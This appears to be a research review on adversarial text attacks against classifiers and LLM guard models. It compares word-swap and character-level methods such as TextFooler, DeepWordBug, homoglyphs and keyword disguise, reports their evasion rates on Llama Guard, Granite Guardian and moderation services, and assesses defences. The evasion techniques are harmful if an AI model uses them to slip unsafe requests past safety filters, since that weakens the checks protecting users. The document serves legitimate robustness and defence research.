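PWWS's rating drops by more than a point when readers see the context, as one would expect if its synonyms often have the wrong sense. BAE has the worst ratings even though it requires the highest sentence similarity of the four attacks, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that sentence encoders are barely sensitive to changes in meaning.

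Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every one of its swaps is valid. If *a*_i is the share of successful attacks that changed exactly *i* words, and *p* is the share of single swaps that readers accept, then the share of valid attacks is approximately

Σ_i *a*_i × *p*^*i*.

For TextFooler, *p* is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time. With two words the chance is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%, and with three it is about 1.4%. As a made-up example, suppose 10% of attacks change one word, 15% change two and the rest change three or more. The one-word attacks contribute 2.4 percentage points, the two-word attacks 0.9 and the others at most 1.0, so between 3.3% and 4.3% of all attacks are valid.

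Using the real counts, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, along with a slightly smaller share of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning.

### How far to trust the estimate

The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that this makes their estimate generous. One reason is that a reader who sees several changes at once is harder to satisfy. Another is that most of the attacks choose their final swap for its similarity to the original, so the earlier swaps are worse than average. This second reason is weak for one-word attacks, which make up a large part of the 4%. Their only swap is the final one, so it should be better than average.

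Good swaps may also cluster, because some texts have more words with close synonyms than others. In the extreme case, the swaps in each text are either all good or all bad, and 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid no matter how many words they changed. That is six times the published estimate, but the other 76% of attacks would still be invalid.

The ratings are also noisy. In a first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues had to add a note explaining why it doesn't. Careless answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale, which makes it hard for any swap to pass 5. If one of five workers strongly disagrees, the other four must average 6 for the swap to reach 5. A share of 24 in 100 also has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

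The rule that every swap must pass matters even more. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average news story. Even if readers accepted 90% of its swaps, far more than they did, only 39% of nine-word attacks would count as valid under the formula. But a story about football is still about football after one odd word choice, and a text can lose much of its meaning before its correct label changes.

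### Changed meaning and changed labels

Jin and colleagues had run their own human study when they introduced TextFooler, with much more favourable results. Two native speakers judged 100 edited film reviews. Their labels for the edited and original reviews agreed 92% of the time. They also rated each pair of texts as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91.

The wording of the second question explains much of the gap. Two sentences that share most of their words look similar even if they differ on an important point. Morris and colleagues noticed this, so they asked workers directly about meaning. The studies also differed in smaller ways. Jin and colleagues drew the reviews from an attack on an LSTM, which needed slightly fewer changes than the attack on BERT, and they described a higher word-similarity minimum than the sceptics' version used.

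A larger study, however, came close to reproducing the label result. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 people to judge short reviews that nine attacks had edited to fool a smaller relative of BERT. The participants labelled edited and unedited reviews as positive or negative without knowing which had been edited. They also compared edited reviews with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

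| Reviews | Readers gave the correct label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.8% | |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |

The reviews TextFooler edited had clearly lost some of their meaning, but readers could still tell positive from negative almost as well as with unedited reviews, and the three-point difference was not statistically significant. On reviews edited by BAE, readers did little better than chance, so much of BAE's success must have come from blurring or reversing the sentiment.

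Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the text kept less of its meaning as an attack changed more words, but the share of correct labels did not fall. This is evidence against using the validity formula to measure whether labels stay correct, since nearly all edits that change many words fail by that formula.

The corrected success rate depends heavily on how validity is tested. In Hauser and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler succeeded on 90.5% of short Yelp reviews. Counting only the 4% of attacks that they consider valid lowers that rate to below 4%. If we instead discard the 14.1% of texts that Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers labelled wrongly, the rate is about 78%. Even this correction is harsh, because readers also mislabelled 11.2% of the unedited reviews. The same correction lowers BERT-Attack's success rate from 93.5% to about 66%. These figures are approximate because the two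 studies used different texts and models, but the gap between 4% and 78% is far too large for those differences to explain.

Labels held up less well in tasks that compare two texts, where a single word can determine the answer. Jin and colleagues found lower agreement, 85%, when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that readers labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's texts correctly when the task was to compare pairs of questions, mostly because of bad synonyms such as "mechanised" in "mechanical engineer". TextFooler is also one of the more favourable cases among the early attacks. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate comparison with human judges, rated it the best overall of the methods it covered.

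People also find it difficult to fool a classifier without changing a text's meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), researchers asked people to edit film reviews to fool a classifier while following strict rules about validity. Other people judged that only 58% of the edits that changed the classifier's label kept the original sentiment. Changing what a review says may often be the easiest way to change its label.

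The sceptics are therefore right that the edits often changed the text's meaning, and that some attacks also changed its correct label. They have not shown that most of TextFooler's successes on reviews were false. An attack on a safety classifier succeeds only if the edited text is still unsafe, which may be a looser requirement than keeping its full meaning. An evader also may not care whether human readers find the text natural.

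### A defence based on random swaps

Hauser and colleagues based their second argument for BERT's robustness on the attacks' tendency to insert rare words. In the news stories, the words that TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, and the words it inserted appeared a median of 18 times. If BERT fails because its training included so few examples of such words, some training on them should help.

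They therefore used data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training texts. During training, they picked out the most influential words in each text, replaced them with random neighbours from the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses, and kept the original label. This takes fairly little computation because it never requires running an attack. On news topics, training took five and a half hours, compared with 160 hours for a method that generated attacks during training.

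TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on news topics and from 90% to 30% on Yelp reviews, with almost no effect on accuracy for ordinary texts. These are large reductions for such a simple defense. But the attack still worked about half the time on news topics, which is hard to reconcile with the title "BERT is Robust!".

In the next step, when the classifier is in use, the system makes eight copies of each incoming text and randomly replaces 40% of the words in each copy, excluding very common ones. It then adds up the classifier's outputs and gives the label with the highest total. With both steps in place, TextFooler's success rate dropped to about 4% on both datasets, while accuracy on ordinary news stories fell from 94.6% to 93.8%. The defense takes eight times the computation, although four copies worked almost as well.

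The 52% and the 4% come from different kinds of test. For the 52%, TextFooler attacked the newly trained classifier directly. For the 4%, it attacked the classifier without the vote, and Hauser and colleagues then put the finished texts through the vote, which corrected about 92% of the errors on news topics. TextFooler's finished texts tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where a few random swaps can easily push them back. An adaptive attacker would query the complete system and keep editing until the vote itself changed, but Hauser and colleagues did not test this. They accept that a real black-box attacker would face the whole system, which they expect to remain hard to attack, but they leave the question open.

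Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, came closer to answering it by building a very similar defence with 25 copies and letting the attacks query the entire system. Under the TextFooler attack, accuracy on news topics was 85.0%, barely lower than the 86.0% when the attack ignored the vote. In the same comparison, an older defence that replaces rare words with common synonyms fell from 77.5% to 50.7%, probably because an attacker can choose common words.

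This is good evidence that voting does more than catch careless attacks. But Wang and colleagues ran this test only on a small convolutional network, using standard attacks that were not adapted to randomness. An attacker could submit each candidate several times and average the scores, which would remove some of the noise that protects the system but require many more queries.

### Better replacements since 2020

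Taken at face value, the stricter limits of Morris and colleagues suggest that an attacker limited to very close synonyms would get perhaps 5% to 15% of flagged messages past a small safety classifier, compared with the 85% or more suggested by the original attacks. But much of that drop occurred because WordNet and word vectors offered few good replacements in 2020, so strict filters left the attacks with almost nothing to try.

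Later attacks produced better text. *PromptRobust* (2023) describes attacks on prompts for large language models, with settings tuned to preserve meaning, and five volunteers found at least 85% of the altered prompts acceptable. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) ranks and replaces words, as earlier attacks did, but uses a language model to supply the replacements. Human judges rated the results well above those of earlier attacks. Unlike PWWS, a language model can take account of the sense in which a review uses "recommend", so the low success rates under strict limits may not hold for an attacker who uses one.

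## The case that real evaders need neither fluent nor invisible edits: character-level attacks

Many security researchers reject an assumption shared by both sides of the argument over word swaps, that a successful attack leaves a text reading much as it did before. They think someone evading a filter only needs the message to get through and be understood, and that a few obvious misspellings don't prevent either.

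Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, make this case most fully. They point out that researchers edit texts for different reasons. Someone who wants extra training data, or wants to test a model on unusual wording, has good reason to keep the edits small and natural. An evader mainly wants to get past the filter, keep the message intact and use few queries. Chen and colleagues would give up small edits and good grammar whenever these conflict with those three goals, although they accept that clumsy spam gets fewer replies.

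They also assume that evaders see only whether a message passed and know nothing about language models. Their evidence about real evaders is fairly thin. It includes a handful of altered posts from Chinese social media, practitioners' experience, and earlier research on people who promoted illicit services online and disguised images in simple ways.

An earlier paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), looked for real attacks in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none. It also noted that an attacker may not need to alter anything, because every classifier misclassifies some ordinary inputs and the attacker can look for those.

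Others disagreed. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) held that a practical attack must go unnoticed and keep correct grammar, because people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still treated imperceptibility as necessary a year after Chen and colleagues had argued against it. The point about grammar checkers is serious, since a visible edit gives the defender something to detect. But innocent people misspell words too, so a filter that blocked every misspelt message would block many harmless ones.

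### Why one wrong letter can change a label

During training, a review classifier learns that the token "delightful" usually appears in favourable reviews. If someone types "delihgtful" instead, WordPiece would probably split it into odd pieces, as it did with "natuee". These pieces appear in many unrelated words, so the classifier has learned little about which label they indicate. It loses its most direct evidence, though it can sometimes make up for this from the surrounding words.

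The choice of letter matters. When Kumar and colleagues put random typos in 5% of the characters, BERT's F1 score on film reviews fell by 0.14. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, allowed only one character edit per text but chose it to do the most damage, and BERT's accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 90.3% to 45.8%.

A classifier that reads single letters avoids the problem of unfamiliar tokens but has a similar weakness. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) studied a network that builds each word's vector from its letters. Changing "local" to "loral" moved the vector away from that of "local" and close to those of "moral" and "coral".

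### Four ways to choose the edit

HotFlip is a white-box attack, so it can use the classifier's gradients to find the most damaging letter. The classifier represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character. Changing the letter *a* to *b* therefore takes 1 away from one slot and adds 1 to another. If *J* is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier gets further from the correct label, the estimated effect of the change is

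∂*J*/∂*x*_b − ∂*J*/∂*x*_a,

the slope of the loss in slot *b* minus its slope in slot *a*. Suppose that at the last letter of "mood" the slope is 0.2 for "d" and 1.5 for "P". Changing "mood" to "mooP" should then raise the loss by about 1.3.

HotFlip's advantage is speed. A 200-character story and an alphabet of 70 characters give 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character changes, and testing each one would take a separate query. HotFlip estimates the effect of every change from one forward run of the classifier and one backward run, which computes the gradients. The estimates are approximate because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny step, and swapping a letter is a large one. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradients after each change and keeps the ten most promising versions of the text.

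The "mooP" example comes from a real test, in which changing that one letter switched the classifier's label for a news story from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. When HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even counting only wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.9.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same gradient method to swap whole words in film reviews, with strict rules to preserve meaning. They found successful one- or two-word swaps for only 2% of the reviews. The two experiments used different classifiers and texts, and the word version made fewer edits, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, strict limits may hurt word swaps much more than misspellings because most words have few close synonyms, while a reader can recognise a word in many misspelt forms.

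*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that needs only the classifier's scores. Like the word-swap attacks, it first ranks the words by importance. It then makes small spelling changes to the most important ones, as in "this film has a special place in my herat".

On a mixture of spam and ordinary emails, DeepWordBug cut the accuracy of an LSTM from 96.4% to 25.8% by misspelling 30 words in emails that averaged 190. The results on short texts are less impressive than they look because the news stories averaged only 41 words, so the same allowance of 30 edits covered about three-quarters of the text.

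DeepWordBug's edits transferred well between LSTMs, cutting accuracy from about 90% to between 20% and 50%. These classifiers processed whole words and replaced any word outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" token. A misspelling that turned an important word into this token for one classifier would therefore do the same for the others. For the same reason, the kind of misspelling made little difference. Encoders that share a tokeniser would split a misspelling into the same pieces, so there might be some transfer between them too, but these experiments did not test such encoders.

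*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) mixes spelling changes with word swaps. For each important word, it tries five kinds of edit and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most. It succeeded on 66% to 100% of long film reviews when used against ten commercial and public sentiment classifiers. It rarely chose word swaps, because a swap had to keep the meaning and still change the score a lot.

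VIPER doesn't query the classifier. It replaces each character in a text, with a fixed probability, by one that looks similar, such as the same letter with an accent. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) tested this on several language tasks and found that even these random replacements cut performance by up to 82%. The largest drops came on tasks such as dividing sentences into phrases, so the 82% is not an evasion rate.

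### Early tests on toxicity filters

Filters for abusive comments resemble safety classifiers more closely than film-review classifiers do. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues showed in 2017 that adding spaces or dots inside words could drastically change the scores from Perspective, Google's service for rating the toxicity of comments. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues tried a few equally crude changes on hate-speech classifiers. According to *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022), their most effective change was to remove all the spaces from a text and add the word "love". A classifier that takes whole words as input would then receive one unknown word followed by a positive one.

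TextBugger succeeded against Perspective on 60.1% of comments by changing 5.6% of the words, or about three words in an average comment. Edits made against three simpler models, without querying Perspective, succeeded against it 23% to 38% of the time.

These attacks relied on scores from Perspective or another model. Chen and colleagues tested what an evader could do with labels alone. They trained BERT on ten security-related datasets and compared several earlier attacks with a simple one of their own, ROCKET. It pads a text with words common in the class the evader wants, then misspells randomly chosen words until the label changes or it reaches a limit. The table gives the success rates on six of the datasets.

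| Texts | Average words | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug (stronger setting) | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets | 14 | 10.4% | 56.8% | 85.4% | 72.4% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | about 60 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 57.6% | 64.2% |
| Sensitive business emails | 22 | 23.9% | 90.3% | 79.9% | 84.5% |
| Computer-generated product reviews | 67 | 18.2% | 94.6% | 68.8% | 97.2% |
| Spam emails | 311 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
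| Unreliable news | about 500 | 0.4% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.2% |

ROCKET was also cheap. It used an average of 19 queries on the tweets, compared with 139 for BERT-Attack.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the word-swap attacks. TextFooler and BERT-Attack use changes in the score to decide which words to replace, but Chen and colleagues withheld the scores. They also left out an existing attack designed to swap words using labels alone. Later evidence suggests that the scores matter. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) reran several early attacks against hate-speech detectors that return a probability, and word-level attacks succeeded most often.

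ROCKET's results are also hard to interpret because it added 180 copies of one friendly word to the abusive texts, even though the tweets averaged only 14 words. Some of its successes may be due more to this padding than to the misspellings. But DeepWordBug adds no padding and still succeeded on 85% of tweets in its stronger setting, so changing letters can be enough.

ROCKET succeeded on 39% to 97% of texts in the six datasets with short texts, but on no more than 7.2% in the four whose texts averaged about 290 words or more. Attackers who could see scores had needed only about ten word changes to fool BERT on articles of almost 900 words. Without scores, it is much harder to tell which words to change. Subject matter could also explain some of the gap, since BERT was at least 96% accurate on all the long-text datasets before the attacks.

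Label-only access is therefore a real obstacle to disguising a long text, but much less of one for a short message. Evaders who can download the classifier don't face this obstacle, because they can read its scores and compute the gradients that HotFlip uses.

### Three tests of success

Whether these attacks count as successes depends on what the edited text has to do. Take the question "How long should I roast a chicken?" Under the strictest test, a reader must think the edited version means the same as the original, so replacing "roast" with "toast" would fail. A looser test allows misspellings and irrelevant extra words as long as the intended reader can still understand the question. When the target is a guard model, the edited text has to be usable by the chat model it protects. If the chat model replies with a roasting time, the edit has worked, even if a person would have struggled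 to read it.

The sceptics asked people whether word swaps preserved the meaning, which is close to the strictest test, and most swaps failed. Researchers who studied misspellings usually asked readers to label or transcribe the text instead. The table shows the misspelling results beside those of Dyrmishi and colleagues for two word-swap attacks.

| Attack | What readers had to do | Correct on unedited texts | Correct on edited texts |
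|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Choose a news story's topic | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| TextBugger | Judge sentiment or toxicity | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| VIPER, adding accents | Write out the original sentence exactly | 72.5% | 75% |
| TextFooler | Judge a review's sentiment | 88.8% | 85.9% |
| BERT-Attack | Judge a review's sentiment | 88.8% | 71.1% |

TextFooler looks almost as good as HotFlip here, even though its swaps had damaged the reviews' meaning, so a correct label is weak evidence that the meaning survived. VIPER's test was more demanding, because people had to recover the sentence itself. Only six people took part, but they restored at least 93% of the characters even when VIPER had replaced 80% of them. They copied slightly more of the accented sentences perfectly than of the normal ones, but got slightly more characters wrong in the accented sentences overall. The extra errors may be because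 more of the accented sentences happened to contain quotation marks, which people often copied wrongly.

Chen and colleagues came closest to the second test. They asked three people to rate how much of its harmful meaning each edited text kept, from 0 (none) to 2 (all). On the toxic comments, ROCKET averaged 1.98, DeepWordBug 1.03 or 1.45 depending on its setting, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. BERT-Attack's 57% success rate on abusive tweets therefore includes many texts that were probably no longer abusive, and the classifier may have been right to pass them. Word swaps don't always remove so much of the harmful meaning. TextFooler averaged 1.71 on fake product reviews, perhaps because a review can stay fake after almost any change of wording.

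*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) uses this second test as the limit for its attacks, arguing that an evader can alter a text only as far as people can still decipher it. Within that limit, some of its attacks reduced the accuracy of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to that of random guessing.

None of these experiments used the third test, because they had no protected model that had to act on the text. This is a large gap because a person recognises an accented letter by its shape, but a chat model usually receives tokens, just as the classifier does. An edit that breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces for the classifier may do the same for the protected model, so the evader gets past the filter but receives a useless answer. However, a large chat model was trained on far more misspelt text and may recover the word. The evader benefits only from edits that the protected model can understand and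 the classifier cannot, and the early success rates don't measure how common those edits are.

### Repairing the text first

The usual reply is that misspellings are easier to undo than synonyms. An operator can clean up the text before the classifier sees it, without anticipating which words the evader will pick.

Converting look-alike characters back to the originals can be a very effective defense. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a RoBERTa classifier that detects AI-written text. Replacing 20% of the characters with look-alikes from other alphabets let 41% of the texts evade it. NFKC, a standard method for converting variant forms of characters to a common one, made no difference because it doesn't convert letters from other alphabets to Latin ones. A lookup table that did convert them cut the evasion rate to 2%.

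Replacing words one at a time barely worked against the same classifier. On 49 of 50 texts, no swap lowered the score enough to be worth making. The classifier seems to rely on features spread across the whole text, such as varied vocabulary, so the few-words theory does not apply to every encoder. The classifier also flagged 76% of formal human writing at its normal threshold, an unusually high rate that makes the 41% evasion rate more surprising.

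A lookup table can convert only the characters someone has put in it. If it converts Cyrillic letters to Latin ones everywhere, it will also garble genuine Russian, so a multilingual service would need to limit it to words that mix alphabets. Eger and colleagues tried rule-based recovery and two methods that change the model or its training. All three helped considerably against VIPER, but none restored performance to its level on ordinary text.

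Spelling correction is harder, because the correct word isn't always obvious. Li, Ji and colleagues put TextBugger's texts through a commercial spelling checker, which cut the attack's success rate from 60.1% to 35.6% against Perspective and from 61.8% to 14.8% against an IBM classifier. The checker reversed fewer than 10% of the word swaps, which are correctly spelt. An attacker who expects a checker could therefore use more word swaps, but would again face the problem of keeping the meaning.

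Pruthi and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise misspelt words and placed it in front of BERT. The single-letter attack had cut BERT's accuracy to 45.8%, and the network raised it to 75%. This recovered about two-thirds of the loss, but BERT still misclassified 25% of texts, compared with 9.7% before the attack. The method beat both ordinary spelling checkers and training BERT on misspelt examples.

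Pruthi and colleagues also found that the most accurate corrector isn't always the safest. An attacker can try different misspellings of a word until the corrector produces a wrong word that suits them, and has more choices if the corrector can give more different outputs. They call this the corrector's sensitivity. A cruder corrector that turns every unrecognised word into the same neutral word makes more mistakes but gives the attacker fewer outputs to choose from.

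*Robust Encodings* (2020) takes that idea further. It groups words with their likely typos and gives each group a single code, and the classifier sees only the codes. A typo that stays within its group has no effect, which also makes it possible to prove limits on the damage typos can do. However, the codes lose some detail. "Card" and "cart" are one typo apart, so they may have to share a code, and the classifier then can't tell which one was written. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) avoids fixed groups by training a model to rewrite the whole text and remove the attacker's changes. This is more flexible, but it requires running a second model on every message, which uses up some of the computation saved by choosing a small classifier.

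Defences designed for word swaps work poorly against character-level attacks. Chen and colleagues tested one that replaces suspiciously rare words with common ones. On the abusive tweets, it restored the correct label for 85% of TextFooler's successful attacks, but for only 13% of ROCKET's and at most 6% of DeepWordBug's. Their conclusion that defences need to improve is fair for this kind of defence, but they didn't test spelling correction or character conversion, the two obvious responses to misspellings. Their results therefore show what evaders can do to an unprotected BERT, and probably overstate what they could do to a well-prepared filter.

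The protection from cleaning also depends on which version of the text the chat model receives. If the classifier reads the cleaned text and the chat model reads the original, an evader can look for misspellings that the corrector turns into something innocent but the chat model still interprets correctly. If both read the cleaned text, this trick fails because the chat model answers the innocent version. But the corrector could then also alter what other users send to the chat model, including code, unusual names and questions about spelling, where the exact letters matter.

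## Do the early word and character edits fool current guard models?

Of the three views of the early experiments, one implies that changing a handful of words should fool current guard models, another that crude misspellings should, and the third that hardly any edit that keeps the meaning should.

### Misspelled and disguised keywords

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, ran one of the broadest tests of word and character edits. They gave 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones to 13 guard models and two set-ups of Mistral, a general-purpose language model.

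A program picked out each prompt's keywords, and the researchers put one random typo in each keyword. "How long should I roast a chicken?" might become "How long should I roasr a chivken?". They made five versions of each prompt: four that each used one kind of typo, and one that used a mixture.

Bassani and Sanchez also tested two heavier changes. Keyword disguise, which they tried in six forms, alters the spelling of keywords more drastically. Veiled wording replaces direct language with hints and euphemisms. They wrote the veiled prompts by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

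The table shows the false negative rates of six of the models. For typos and disguises, a prompt counts as missed if at least one of its versions got through.

| Guard model | Unedited | Typos | Disguised keywords | Veiled wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 1% | 20% | 32% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 3% | 44% | 50% | 34% |
| MD-Judge (academic) | 3% | 47% | 64% | 39% |
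| Shield Gemma 9B (Google) | 28% | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B (IBM) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | 1% | 5% | 4% | 6% |

The result for Llama Guard 3 8B matters most in practice because the model accounted for 56% of all guard-model downloads in February 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. It missed only 6% to 13% of unsafe prompts with any one kind of typo. The 20% figure applies to an evader who can try all five versions of a prompt and see whether one gets through.

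If misses had been independent across the five versions, about 39% of the prompts would have had at least one version that got through. The actual figure was half that, so the misses were concentrated on certain prompts. An evader whose prompt keeps getting caught would probably gain less from more random typos than the single-typo rates suggest.

Bassani and Sanchez chose keywords without using the guard's output, whereas DeepWordBug used the target's scores to find the words worth misspelling. That made their test easier for the guards than the early attacks were for BERT, but misspelling every keyword instead of just a few made it harder. The sample is also small, so a rate of 20% across 100 prompts has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

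### Why both error rates matter

All four Granite models missed at most 5% of the unsafe prompts with typos, even counting the worst of the five versions, but typos also made them flag more safe prompts. They flagged 1% to 3% of the unedited safe prompts and between 7% and 62% of the safe prompts with typos, depending on the model and the kind of typo. None of the other 11 models flagged more than 3% of the safe prompts with typos.

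A low false negative rate can therefore have two causes. The guard may recognise the unsafe request despite the misspelling, or it may flag misspelled text whether or not it is unsafe. Both lead to a flag on unsafe prompts, so telling them apart also requires safe prompts with the same typos, which a guard that recovers the meaning will pass.

Subtracting the percentage of safe prompts flagged from the percentage of unsafe prompts flagged gives a simple combined score. A perfect guard scores 100, and a guard that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The next table shows this score for typos that replace one letter with another, which caused the most false alarms.

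| Guard model | Unsafe missed | Safe flagged | Difference, with typos | Difference, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 13% | 2% | 85 | 99 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 19% | 80 | 98 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 23% | 3% | 74 | 96 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 1% | 27% | 72 | 99 |
| Shield Gemma 9B | 43% | 0% | 57 | 72 |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 0% | 62% | 38 | 96 |

By this measure, Llama Guard 3 8B handled the typos best, and the Granite model that missed no unsafe prompts handled them worst. Every guard in the table became worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, but they made different kinds of mistakes.

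The measure gives both kinds of error equal weight, which few operators would do. It also depends on the threshold. If typos raise the Granite models' scores for safe and unsafe prompts alike, a higher threshold might remove many of the false alarms without letting many unsafe prompts through. Bassani and Sanchez did not test this.

The same problem is more severe with disguised keywords. With one form of disguise, the four Granite models flagged 92% to 99% of safe prompts, so their success in catching unsafe ones means very little. With another, the two 8-billion-parameter Granite models apparently recognized the keywords despite the disguise, since they missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts and flagged at most 1% of safe ones. The Granite models missed only 3% to 9% of unsafe prompts with veiled wording, but these rates are harder to interpret because there were no safe prompts for comparison.

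Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe how misleading a test can be when it has almost no safe text. In their Polish test set, 97% of the prompts concern crime, so a classifier that labels every text "crime" gets an F1 score of 0.91. When they used this set to choose thresholds for their own classifier, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime.

False alarms on misspelled text would affect many innocent people. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 40% of real messages to language models contain typos or grammatical errors.

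### Can the chat model still read the text?

Bassani and Sanchez say that most large language models can understand prompts altered in these ways, but they tested only the guards. They also point out that a prompt that evades a guard won't necessarily get an unsafe answer.

David and colleagues came closer to testing both sides. They studied probes, which are very small classifiers that take a chat model's internal vectors as input instead of the text. Running a probe adds almost no compute because the chat model already computes those vectors. The team trained one on 29 public datasets to separate malicious messages from ordinary ones, using the vector at the last token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B.

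An average of 3.3 character edits per message lowered the probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms. The edits included wrong neighbouring keys, misplaced capitals and full stops in place of question marks. A language model judge rated the user's intent as preserved in 94.6% of the pairs it compared.

So a chat model can interpret a message correctly while a probe, a classifier that reads the model's vectors, gets it wrong. The probe seems to fail because many of the edits were near the end of the message, where it took its reading. A typo turned the vector at the misspelled token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect shrank to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

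This also suggested a simple repair. David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the user's message and took the reading there, a few tokens later, which cut the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Probes that combined the vectors of the whole message lost at most half a point on these edits, but even the better ones lost about 3.8 points when typos affected every second word.

These results support the view that clumsy edits can work for evaders, since the chat model recovers from ordinary typos better than the probe does. They don't show that this holds for the heavier disguises. A probe also doesn't closely resemble a separate encoder, which has its own tokeniser and was trained on much less misspelled text.

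### Word swaps against moderation services

Bassani and Sanchez did not test synonym swaps. The best recent evidence on those comes from hate-speech detection, where Becker and colleagues repeated an earlier study, *HateBench*, to see whether its results still held. They reran the early attack programs on two commercial detectors, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's omni-moderation, and on TweetHate, a public model.

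They found that 5% of that study's texts counted as evading OpenAI's detector before anyone had edited them, because the threshold used to select texts was lower than the one used to judge the attacks. The table gives the results for a new random sample of 120 texts, all of which the three detectors had flagged at the correct thresholds.

| Attack | What it changes | Perspective | omni-moderation | TweetHate |
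|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 71.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| TextBugger | Letters and words | 76.7% | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| PWWS | Words | 84.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| TextFooler | Words | 88.3% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| TextFooler, group names protected | Words | 76.7% | 83.3% | 92.8% |

These rates count only errors that help an evader, and they are close to the rates against BERT in 2019 and 2020. For hate speech, at least, evasion was not much harder than the headline figures implied, although the early fake-news results had suggested it might be.

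The sceptics' objection still applies, because an attack can "succeed" by making a text less hateful. Becker and colleagues checked for this by hand on ten edited texts for each combination of attack and detector. For the word and character attacks, 70% to 100% of the texts were as hateful as before. The most common problem was that the attack had replaced the name of the targeted group, so they also ran a version of TextFooler that leaves such names alone. This version succeeded 77% to 93% of the time, and nearly all of the texts they checked remained hateful.

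Ten texts is a very small sample, but if 30% of TextFooler's successes against omni-moderation were false, the corrected success rate would be about 64%. This is far above the 5% to 14% that Morris and colleagues obtained with strict limits on word swaps, and closer to the TextFooler estimate that counted an edit as valid when readers still gave the text its correct label.

OpenAI's newer detector was somewhat harder to fool than the one it replaced. On the texts from the original study, the version of TextFooler that protects group names succeeded 82.5% of the time against the newer one, compared with 95.5% against the older one.

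All of these attacks used the detector's scores, and most needed more than 100 queries per text (PWWS needed over 400). The rates in the table are therefore closer to what someone who had downloaded the guard could achieve.

Becker and colleagues ran a separate test that is more relevant to an evader without that access. They trained BERT and RoBERTa models to imitate each detector, ran TextFooler against the imitations, and tried each finished text once on the real detector. The imitations agreed with the originals on 92% to 95% of ordinary texts, but only 21% to 52% of the attacks also worked on the originals. That is still somewhat higher than the 14% to 29% transfer rate between BERT models on film reviews. But the imitations needed several thousand texts labelled by the target detector, and worked less well with fewer.

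*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) tested a word-swap attack that had access to the classifiers' gradients. The attack fooled BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers on 33% to 69% of all texts. The paper also reports that attacks cut the classifiers' accuracy to nearly zero, but it measured that accuracy on texts whose edits had already fooled the classifier, so a figure near zero was inevitable.

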